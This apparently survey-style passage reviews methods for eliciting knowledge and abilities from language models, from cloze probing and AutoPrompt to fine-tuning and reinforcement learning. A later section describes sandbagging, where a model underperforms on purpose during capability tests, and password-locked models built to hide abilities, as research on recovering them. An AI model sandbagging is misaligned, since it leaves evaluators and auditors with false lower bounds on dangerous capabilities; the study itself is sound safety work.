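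The comparison also slightly understates how well prompts can work, because Wu and colleagues picked three of each kind at random instead of using the best ones. For one relation, they put ordinary wording back between the names and the answers while keeping the same number of examples. The bare pairs did about as well as the worded ones, and better with some models. This suggests that the gain comes mostly from having many examples, and that leaving out the words neither helps nor hurts much.

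In a larger multiple-choice test, Wu and colleagues ran 49 models on 20,000 facts in 50 relations. Bigger models usually did better than smaller ones of the same family. Llama 2, for instance, scored 74 percent with 7 billion parameters and 85 percent with 70 billion. Versions fine-tuned to follow instructions nearly always scored lower than the models they were made from. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that such training reduces latent knowledge, but it may just make the knowledge harder to recover this way. A model that has learned to answer requests could be worse at continuing a bare list of names and dates even if it still stores all the dates.

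### Right answers that never come out

BERT put Florence second, and P@1 ignores that. On T-REx, the right answer was in BERT-large's top ten for about 60 percent of facts and in its top hundred for about 80 percent. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, apply much the same idea to newer models. Their example is the capital of Washington State, for which a model may answer "Seattle" while also giving a high probability to the correct "Olympia". Their measure is

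$$\text{Hits@}k=\frac{N^{k}_{\text{correct}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of questions and $N^{k}_{\text{correct}}$ is the number for which the right answer is among the model's $k$ most probable tokens.

They report that Llama 3 8B goes from 17.2 percent at $k=1$ to 57.9 percent at $k=5$ on facts from DBpedia, a database made from Wikipedia. The tables in their appendix give lower figures for $k=5$, between 36.9 and 48.3 percent depending on how well known the subjects are. At $k=100$, the model reaches about 90 percent.

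This result may overstate how much unused knowledge the model has, because the scoring is very lenient. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive letters with the right answer, so "the" is a hit for "Netherlands". With a hundred tokens to choose from, some matches will happen by accident, and Tao and colleagues don't say how many.

Another of their experiments is more convincing. Their prompt lets the model answer "unsure" and gives an example, a question about the capital of an invented country, Wernythedia. When a model answered "unsure", they removed that and other empty responses from the list of candidates, took the most probable remaining token, and let the model continue from there. On well-known subjects from DBpedia, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 9.8 to 13.6 percent. Llama 3 70B improved the most, from 11.2 to 23.0 percent, and Mistral 7B hardly improved.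 Some models can clearly give correct answers to questions where they first output "unsure", but for most models the gain is a few percentage points.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, ask whether a model's activations contain more knowledge than its output probabilities do. They need a definition of knowledge that works for both. Let $S(q,a)$ be any method that uses the model to score how good an answer $a$ is to a question $q$. Pair every correct answer $a$ with every plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and write $\Omega$ for the set of pairs. The model's knowledge, according to $S$, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

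$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{I}\big(S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $K$ is the average over different phrasings of the question, and the model is said to know the fact perfectly if $K=1$. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a method that uses its activations gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every method that uses only output probabilities.

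One of the questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B gives the answer "BMW" a probability of 76 percent, "Volvo" 1.2 percent, and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. The list has two correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so $K=3/8$. A probe reading the model's activations ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so by that method $K=1$. The probe gives "Volvo" a score of only 0.08, which would count as a "no" if it had to judge that answer on its own, but $K$ depends only on the order of the scores.

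The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, added the true one if it hadn't come up, and had a language model grade them all. They trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could answer. They compared the probe with the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

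The probe did best for every model and every kind of question. Its average $K$ was 40 percent higher than that of the best competing method, with a gap of 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. In 9 percent of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts, so repeated sampling does not reveal everything the model has stored. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 percent if the sampled answers had always included the true one.

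Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, doubt that much of this kind of knowledge is hidden. They asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time. Given a valid and an invalid conclusion, a probe ranked the valid one higher 96 percent of the time. The gap between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 89 percent. The model was so biased toward "yes" that the "yes" score was higher even for invalid conclusions. Raising the gap required for a "yes" increased accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without any access to the model's activations.

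A lean like this can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking, and $K$ depends only on the ranking. Villuri and colleagues have another result that is more of a problem for the paper. When models wrote out their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did, and they say earlier studies have not controlled for such features. This may matter less for *Inside-Out*, because *Inside-Out* compares short names given in answer to the same question, and because Villuri and colleagues tested logic and mazes, not stored facts. Still, the probe is trained on labeled examples and the output probabilities are not, and this advantage could account for some of the 40 percent gap.

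### Which of these is knowing?

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use two definitions, one for storing a fact and one for knowing it. They sample eight answers to each question and write $g(q)$ for the share that are correct. A model *encodes* a fact $f$ if

$$\exists\, q\in\mathcal{E}_f:\; g(q)>0.5,$$

where $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains two tasks that give the model the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact, cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact if

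$$\forall\, q\in Q_f:\; g(q)>0.5,$$

where $Q_f$ contains four questions without the passage. Two ask for the object and two ask for the subject. For example, a model has to say both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95 to 98 percent of the 2,150 facts tested. They fail to recall 26 to 34 percent without reasoning and 11 to 12 percent with it. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages, almost as many as from the most visited. But it can directly recall only 63 percent of the encoded facts from the least visited pages, compared with 85 percent from the most visited. A hundred-word passage gives more clues than a question, so some of the facts counted as encoded may have been guessed correctly, though Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that are hard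 to guess.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses a much looser standard. It tests whether a model can give the identifier of a biomedical term, and counts one right answer in 50 samples as latent knowledge. This is reasonable for identifiers, which are hard to guess, but would be useless for yes-or-no questions.

| Source | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Petroni and colleagues | Rank the right word first in one cloze sentence |
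| Wu and colleagues | Find the right answer the most probable of 100, after 50 example pairs |
| Tao and colleagues | Have part of the right answer among its top $k$ tokens |
| *Inside-Out* | Rank every correct answer above every wrong one, by a given scoring method |
| *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* | Give the right answer at least once in 50 samples |
| Calderon and colleagues, "encodes" | Usually answer correctly in at least one of two tasks with the original passage |
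| Calderon and colleagues, "knows" | Usually answer correctly on all four questions |

These standards can disagree about the same model and the same fact. Gemma ranks BMW first as the manufacturer of the Volvo B58, so it doesn't know the answer by a rule like that of Petroni and colleagues. It also fails the stricter standard of Calderon and colleagues, since it would hardly ever answer correctly. Its chance of answering "Volvo" is 1.2 percent per sample, so it has about a 45 percent chance of doing so at least once in 50 samples and thus counting as having "latent knowledge" in that sense. According to the probe in *Inside-Out*, it knows the answer perfectly.

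Wu and colleagues raise a further difficulty. If a model continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin", it has connected Germany to Berlin in the same way as France to Paris, but this doesn't show that it links the relation to the word "capital". Completing "The capital of Germany is" correctly shows that a model can use the word, but not that it relates Germany and Berlin to France and Paris.

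None of these definitions mentions training, although "stored" suggests that the model learned the fact in training. *LUMOS* (2026) criticizes both question-based tests and probes for rarely checking what was in a model's training data. Without that check, a model that answers correctly may have read the fact or worked it out from others, and a wrong answer may be about something the model never had a chance to learn.

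## Searching for prompts that bring out knowledge

Jiang and colleagues generated alternatives to LAMA's hand-written templates in two ways. First, they searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words connecting the two. "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "x was born in y". If the useful words aren't between the subject and the object, a program that analyzes grammar finds them, so "The capital of France is Paris" becomes "capital of x is y". Second, they paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back, which can turn "x shares a border with y" into "x adjoins y".

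They then tested up to 40 candidate prompts per relation on about 950 training facts, none of which are in LAMA. The best single prompts raised the accuracy of BERT-base, the smaller BERT model, from 31.1 to 34.1 percent. Small changes in wording sometimes had large effects, as when replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a prompt about an athlete's position raised accuracy by 23 percentage points.

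Different prompts retrieve different facts, so Jiang and colleagues also combined them. For a subject $x$ and relation $r$, each possible answer $y$ gets the score

$$s(y\mid x,r)=\sum_i w_{r,i}\,\log P(y\mid x,t_{r,i}),$$

where $t_{r,i}$ is the $i$-th prompt and $w_{r,i}$ is its weight, learned from the training facts. The logarithm penalizes an answer heavily if any prompt with a substantial weight makes it very unlikely. The best combination, of mined and hand-written prompts, reached 39.6 percent. When every distinct answer counts equally, the same combination improves accuracy only from 22.8 to 26.6 percent, so much of the gain was on common answers.

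Jiang and colleagues wanted prompts that "most effectively elicit any knowledge contained in the LM itself". They briefly tried using the model's gradients to guide the search, but found this unstable, and the resulting prompts were often not natural English.

### AutoPrompt

In *AUTOPROMPT*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) got gradient-guided search to work by not requiring the prompts to be natural English. The paper, subtitled "Eliciting Knowledge from Language Models with Automatically Generated Prompts", appeared about a year before the 2021 report that gave ELK its name.

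An AutoPrompt prompt consists of the input, a few "trigger tokens" and a gap. For LAMA, the input is the subject of the fact, and facts with the same relation share one set of five or seven trigger tokens. The tokens start as blanks, and the program replaces them one at a time to make the right answers more probable.

Running the model once for every possible replacement would take far too long, so the program first estimates which ones are promising. The model represents each token as an embedding, and the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the trigger's embedding would most increase the log-probability of the right answer. The program picks the $k$ tokens with the highest estimates:

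$$\mathcal V_{\text{cand}}=\underset{w\in\mathcal V}{\text{top-}k}\;\left[\mathbf w_{\text{in}}^{\top}\,\nabla \log p(y\mid x_{\text{prompt}})\right].$$

Here $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary, $\mathbf w_{\text{in}}$ is the embedding of token $w$, and the gradient is with respect to the embedding of the current trigger token. One gradient is enough to score the whole vocabulary. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient were $(2,-1)$, a token with embedding $(1,0)$ would score 2 and one with $(0,1)$ would score −1, so the first would be the better candidate.

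The estimate is rough because it assumes a small change, and swapping words is a large one. The program therefore runs the model on each of the $k$ candidates, using a separate batch of training examples, and keeps the best. It repeats this many times and returns the prompt that did best on a further set of examples.

In sentiment analysis, the answer is "positive" or "negative", and many words in the gap could indicate each one. AutoPrompt chooses a set of words for each label and adds up their probabilities. It finds these words by training a small classifier on the model's activations at the gap and taking the words that the classifier associates most strongly with each label. The words for "positive" include "marvelous" and, less obviously, "philanthrop".

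Shin and colleagues tested BERT-base and RoBERTa, a similar but larger model. On movie reviews, RoBERTa scored 85.2 percent with the hand-written prompt "this movie was ___" and 91.4 percent with "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally ___", compared with 96.7 percent when fine-tuned. Natural language inference is the task of determining whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. With the three cases equally common, RoBERTa scored 69.3 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing and 84.0 percent for a fine-tuned BERT. On LAMA's facts, BERT-base scored 43.3 percent using only one AutoPrompt prompt per relation, compared with 39.6 percent using Jiang and colleagues' combinations.

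The verb "elicit" takes several objects in the paper. Shin and colleagues apply it to probes as well as prompts, and call prompting "a more direct approach for eliciting knowledge". That knowledge may be "linguistic, factual, commonsense, or task-specific", so it includes the ability to classify a review. They also write that AutoPrompt "elicits better average performance" than fine-tuning with only ten training examples. *Incorporating and Eliciting Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, a dissertation by Logan, one of Shin's colleagues, also describes prompting as a way of eliciting knowledge. In all these uses, the researchers already have the right answers, which AutoPrompt needs in order to run.

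### Recalling facts or learning them

Relying on those right answers is also a weakness of the method, because the search might find prompts that make the model better at guessing. The score would then no longer be a lower bound on what the model has stored.

Shin and colleagues anticipated the crudest version of this problem and barred proper nouns and the training answers from being trigger tokens. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, show that the ban didn't work. AutoPrompt's prompt for the position a person held is "explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", which BERT completes with "bishop" for every person in the test. For six of the 41 relations, AutoPrompt's prompts produce the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues' much more natural prompts can also favor a common answer. Changing "has the position of ___" to "has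 the position of a ___" raises the share of "bishop" from 9.5 to 50.9 percent, while the correct share is 27.3 percent.

Training on some facts can help predict others. Researchers had assumed it couldn't, since knowing Dante's birthplace doesn't help predict John Donne's. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption by training a simple word-counting classifier on AutoPrompt's training facts, without a language model. It got 24.6 percent of LAMA right. It had learned, for example, that an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

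To check whether prompts can exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues then searched for prompts for a BERT whose parameters they had reset to random values. This network has stored no facts, so any right answers must come from the search. AutoPrompt got no answers right. OptiPrompt, a stronger method they had developed, replaces the trigger tokens with vectors that need not match any word. It scored 19.9 percent on the random network, almost entirely by producing the most common answer, and 50.8 percent on the trained BERT with the same questions.

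AutoPrompt may have scored zero only because a fully random network is too hard for it to search. When Zhong and colleagues reset only the embeddings, AutoPrompt got 57.5 percent of the questions about continents right by making the model output "Antarctica".

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) also reports that tuned vectors can steer untrained networks very effectively. One limit is that no tuned prompt can optimally adapt a model trained to predict flips of coins with every possible bias to a mixture of two coins. According to *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which summarizes the theory, this kind of tuning can teach a task only if the task isn't too different from what the model saw in training.

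Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into "easy" and "hard" facts to see how much of the improvement was real. A fact is easy if the word-counting classifier can predict it, or if either of two BERTs can after being partly or fully randomized and then fine-tuned on the training facts. All other facts are hard. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy in percent.

| Prompts | 23,493 hard facts | 10,546 easy facts | All 34,039 facts |
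|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.3 | 41.5 | 31.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, mostly single prompts | 25.6 | 47.0 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7 | 68.2 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0 | 75.6 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but by only 2.4 on hard ones. OptiPrompt's advantage on hard facts is 8.7 points, which is better evidence that a prompt search can recover stored facts. For example, OptiPrompt correctly gives Ottawa as the place where the Canadian prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King worked, while AutoPrompt gives Montreal.

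The split is imperfect. BERT may well have stored a fact that a simple classifier can also guess. The hand-written prompts, which use no training facts, get 41.5 percent of the easy facts right. Zhong and colleagues also warn that some hard facts may be predictable from patterns their three classifiers missed.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, are more pessimistic and conclude that "better" prompts are just those that fit the test's answers better. They built a second test with the same relations as LAMA, but with every answer equally common. With hand-written prompts, BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4 percent on LAMA to 16.5 percent on the new test, because it kept giving the answers that are common in LAMA. It gave its five most frequent answers for each relation to 52 percent of the new questions, though the five most frequent correct answers were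 right for only 8 percent.

One of their examples is hard to explain any other way. For the place where a person worked, the prompt "x was born in y" scores 40.3 percent, while "x used to work in y" scores 11.0. The citizenship example is less convincing. The prompt "x returned to y" scores 43.6 percent and the hand-written "x is y citizen" scores zero, but the hand-written prompt calls for an adjective like "Danish", and the answer key contains only country names. Some of the improvement may come from getting the answer in the right form rather than from recalling or guessing a fact.

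Always giving the most common answer would score less than 2 percent on the new test, so BERT must be using the subject's name to reach 16.5 percent, and in many cases it probably does know the fact. Later work supports both sides. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) confirms that prompts found with gradients overfit more than hand-written or paraphrased ones. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) finds that models hold more facts than even the best single template reveals. Both can be true because a prompt can lead a model to guess some facts correctly while failing to retrieve others that it knows.

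### Eliciting reasoning

In general work on prompting, researchers soon used "elicit" with "reasoning" as its object. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight examples in the prompt, each with the steps written out before the answer. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when the examples give only final answers, but when they include the steps, it writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9.

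Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. With it, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM did better than a GPT-3 that had been fine-tuned for such problems and had a second model checking its answers. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters didn't benefit, and wrote fluent but illogical reasoning steps.

Wei and colleagues considered whether the worked examples merely help the model access knowledge from training. They tested this by moving the reasoning after the answer, where the model can't use it to reach the answer. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, and they concluded that reasoning helps "for reasons beyond just activating knowledge". The test doesn't rule out that the steps bring out knowledge as the model writes them. In another of their examples, about whether a pear would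 sink in water, the reasoning first states that a pear's density is about 0.6 grams per cubic centimeter, less than that of water, and the answer depends on that fact.

Wei and colleagues also extend the lower-bound argument from facts to abilities, writing that standard prompting "only provides a lower bound on the capabilities of large language ...". The risk of learning from the prompt is smaller here, because eight examples contain much less information than a thousand training facts, but the examples do demonstrate a procedure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this for their simplest tasks, such as joining the last letters of two names, where the model only has to repeat the demonstrated steps with new letters. They leave open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

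In *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, Yu, An and Schubert (2024) use "knowledge elicitation" for a single step in a prompting method. They ask one instance of a model to list facts relevant to a question, then give the list and the question to a second instance. For example, when the question is whether a golf ball or a clear vase is less likely to share a material with a mosquito net, the first instance lists what each object is made of.

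Across three models, this method scored 4.7 to 6.0 points higher than an instruction to think step by step on three published tests of common-sense and science questions. On one of those tests, though, asking the question directly scored the same as this method. Nobody checks the list before the second instance uses it, so "elicited knowledge" here means whatever the first instance writes, whether or not it is true.

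### Supplying knowledge instead

Prompts can also supply facts that a model lacks. Xu, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Elicitation*, call existing prompt optimization "elicitation-based" because it assumes that the right prompt can bring out abilities the model already has. They argue that this fails in specialized fields where the model lacks the knowledge, and propose Knowledge-Provision-based Prompt Optimization (KPPO), which puts the knowledge in the prompt.

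In each round, a small model answers five training questions. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, identifies the knowledge missing from the wrong answers and writes new prompts that include it, arranged as an outline of topics and notes. The program tests these prompts on the ten most recent training questions and keeps those that lead to more correct answers than the prompt they came from. If two prompts have the same net gain, it ranks the one that changes fewer results higher. For example, a prompt that fixes two answers and breaks none ranks above one that fixes three and breaks one. After 60 rounds, the program uses a separate set of questions to choose the final prompt.

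Xu and colleagues tested the method on 15 sets of questions, 13 of them medical, one legal and one financial. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 60.1 | 57.5 |
| Best "elicitation-based" method for each model | 61.5 | 58.9 |
| Web search to check and edit answers | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| KPPO | 67.6 | 64.9 |

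Llama's largest gain, from 28.3 to 51.7 percent, was on a test of medical codes. In one question, the model is asked what the procedure code 03190Z means. A rival method's prompt includes advice to analyze prefixes and suffixes, while KPPO's prompt includes the fact that the ending "0Z" means the procedure used no device. This gives the model information that encouragement could not replace if the model had never learned it.

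It's less clear that the small model never learned the missing fact. Xu and colleagues infer gaps in knowledge from wrong answers, but Calderon and colleagues found that even very strong models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. Stating the fact in the prompt fixes the answer whether the model never learned it or learned it but failed to recall it. Telling these cases apart would require testing whether the small model could produce the fact in some other way.

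KPPO gets its knowledge from the training answers and from DeepSeek-V3, so it provides knowledge to one model partly by eliciting it from another. An audit by Gemini 3 Pro and human checkers found that 92.5 percent of the content was accurate. DeepSeek's knowledge isn't enough by itself. When DeepSeek wrote a short summary from the first ten training questions, Llama's average fell to 58.4 percent, so repeatedly correcting specific mistakes seems to matter.

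There is also no sharp line between the two kinds of optimization. With the same number of rounds as KPPO, a supposedly elicitation-based method called PromptAgent raised Qwen's score on the medical codes from 35.0 to 50.0 percent, close to KPPO's 53.3. Newer optimizers explicitly combine the two. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) instructs an AI agent to work out what "strategy or domain knowledge" would have prevented each error and add it to the prompt, for instance by suggesting Euler's formula for geometry problems.

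Xu and colleagues use the term "elicitation-based" for a group of recent prompt optimizers and cite no source for it. Their 53 references include neither AutoPrompt nor the 2021 report. They do cite Wei and colleagues, but as an example of designing prompts by hand. Other work on prompt optimization still cites AutoPrompt, including *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026).

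## Drawing out abilities by testing and fine-tuning

Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. As in tests of factual recall, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and an underestimate could lead the developer to release a dangerous model. Capability elicitation is the attempt to raise that bound. Evaluators rewrite the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, build programs that let it work over many steps, or train it on the task.

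In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it exhibit the capability. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. KPPO's prompts, which contain the meanings of medical codes, probably wouldn't count as reasonable either.

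By this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because there may be a prompt that nobody has tried. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a developer or auditor if the model has it but that person doesn't know how to bring it out. This can happen by accident, as when some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A company might also deliberately hide its model's abilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions, or a model might underperform on purpose during tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

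### Password-locked models

Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden abilities, and when a model fails a test, nobody knows how well it could have done. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built models in which they deliberately hid abilities.

They started with a strong model and a much weaker one, which for programming were a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained the strong model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the weak model's answers when it didn't. They then fine-tuned this "locked" model without using the password and measured how much of its performance it recovered.

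The four main tasks were programming, math, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. When the answers were long, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a full solution. Fine-tuning on examples from one branch of math unlocked the other branches, and fine-tuning could also unlock abilities hidden behind a different password.

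Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples were poor. When trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model did better than Llama 7B, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalization. But it often stayed far below its performance with the password, however many examples it got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests for dangerous abilities in Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier version of Claude. Performance at explaining mistakes in code also never fully recovered, even with good examples, probably because the model couldn't imitate them well.

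The researchers also tried training without good examples. In each of 50 rounds of one method, the model wrote 640 solutions, a program picked the 64 best, and the model trained on those. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It worked less well in math, because the weak model was so bad at math that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to learn from. A model locked to output random tokens didn't recover at all.

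These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked through fine-tuning. The strong models had also practiced the task before being locked, which may have made the ability easier to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is effective on current models but may be unreliable without good examples, such as when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task.

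### What fine-tuning brings out and what it adds

One example can't teach a model to program, so the models in these experiments must already have had the ability. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the usual evidence. About 1,000 well-chosen examples can turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, and the tokens whose probabilities change most are mainly stylistic.

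Zhao and colleagues also compared activations before and after fine-tuning. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the similarity score (maximum 1) stayed above 0.98 through layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. This fits the hypothesis, but storing a new fact might take only a small change, so high similarity doesn't rule out that fine-tuning adds facts. Zhao and colleagues themselves think that fine-tuning encodes new information the same way as pretraining, only from much less data.

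Facts make a better test, because researchers can train a model on some facts and ask it about others. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, fine-tuned a Llama model on questions about countries, sports and occupations for which the answer was always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". They then tested it on questions of the same kinds with other answers, which the model couldn't have learned from the training examples. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 20.1 percent to 44.5 percent when the training questions were about well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, and to 37.4 percent when they were about obscure ones, such as an actor named Edwin Wallock. Some of the gain may come from learning the expected form of answer, but that can't explain why training on well-known subjects helped more, because both training sets have the same answers.

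Ghosal and colleagues explain the difference as follows. A model can give someone's occupation by recalling the person or by guessing a common occupation. Training on people it barely knows rewards guessing. In a simplified one-layer network, they prove that the model gets a fact wrong when

$$\text{Att}_s\le\frac{d}{S(s,r,a)},$$

where $\text{Att}_s$ is the weight the network gives to the subject's name, $S(s,r,a)$ measures how strongly it has stored the link between the subject and the answer, and $d$ is a constant. If fine-tuning lowers the weight on names, the weakly stored facts are the first to disappear from the model's answers, although they are still in its parameters. This may also be part of the reason why Wu and colleagues' instruction-tuned models recalled fewer facts.

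Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that models answered factual questions best after fine-tuning on 240 examples, and did up to 14 percent worse after 1,920. They could restore the most-changed parameters to their original values, undoing up to 90 percent of the updates, without reducing accuracy. In some cases, this improved accuracy by more than 10 percent.

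Ye and colleagues sorted the facts by how often the original model could complete them, using 21 wordings and ten samples of each. After they trained Llama 3 8B on 1,920 examples, it still correctly answered less than 2 percent of the test facts that the original model had never completed. For facts that the original model had completed more than three quarters of the time, the figure was 83 to 93 percent, depending on the training set. So training on one set of facts barely helped the model produce other facts unless it could already produce them.

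Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, study a different question, whether a model can learn the facts it trains on. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 medical terms and their identifiers, such as "ataxia" and HP:0001251. They take the term "latent knowledge" from *Inside-Out* and use it for facts that are in the parameters but that the model doesn't reliably give when it always picks the most probable next token (deterministic decoding). Their test for it is loose, since one right answer in 50 samples is enough.

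The model gave the right identifier for 2.8 percent of the terms initially and 71.9 percent after 20 passes through the training data. It needed an average of 2.9 passes to learn terms with latent knowledge, compared with 11.4 for the rest. After adjusting for how common the terms and identifiers are in medical sources, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi estimate that latent knowledge made the model about 2.6 times as likely to learn a term in any given pass.

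But the model also learned 69.7 percent of the terms for which it had shown no latent knowledge, which is a problem for a strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Fifty samples can miss weak knowledge, but the model also saw each identifier a hundred times, in five wordings per pass, and could have memorized many of them from scratch. Ye and colleagues' models went through their examples only once.

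A second experiment comes closer to elicitation. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalog of what genes do, and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. It got 22 of these right at some point, mostly terms for which it had latent knowledge. Because one right answer after any of the 20 passes was enough to count, some of the 22 may have been temporary fluctuations. The model also gave a wrong answer at least once for 24 of the 43 Gene Ontology terms it had known at the start.

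The hypothesis therefore describes a small amount of fine-tuning fairly well, but with enough repetition fine-tuning adds facts too.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The model is not shown worked solutions, so it can learn only from its own attempts.

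Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained this way with the base models they started from. Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its expected score on that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

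At $p=0.01$, the model usually fails on the first attempt but has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. On Minerva, a math test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions already within its reach, but also makes it lose others. For example, suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of solving each of two problems. If training raises one chance to 90 percent and lowers the other to zero, average accuracy on the first attempt rises from 1 to 45 percent, while pass@256 falls from 92 to 50 percent. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions seemed to add new ways of reasoning.

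One objection is that a model may get the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that if the reasoning has to be correct as well as the answer, the training helps at every value of $k$. Luck can matter a lot on AIME, an American math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, because 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23 percent of the time. But luck can't explain all of the base models' correct answers. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 easier problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They also found base models catching up in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

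Some of the improvement has little to do with reasoning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of a small Qwen model into features, many with a recognizable meaning. The features that training strengthened most had to do with layout, such as breaks between steps and the edges of formulas. Adding these features to the original model's activations raised its score from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, about the same as the trained model's 17.5 percent. But an answer counted only if it was in a particular format, and the share of answers in that format rose from 9 to 60 percent. When Du and colleagues ignored the format, accuracy changed much less.

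Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy, ignoring answer format, from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which looks like a real improvement in solving problems. In a separate test on a related model, Du and colleagues found 29 word problems that the base model had got wrong and the trained version got right, but the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts at each.

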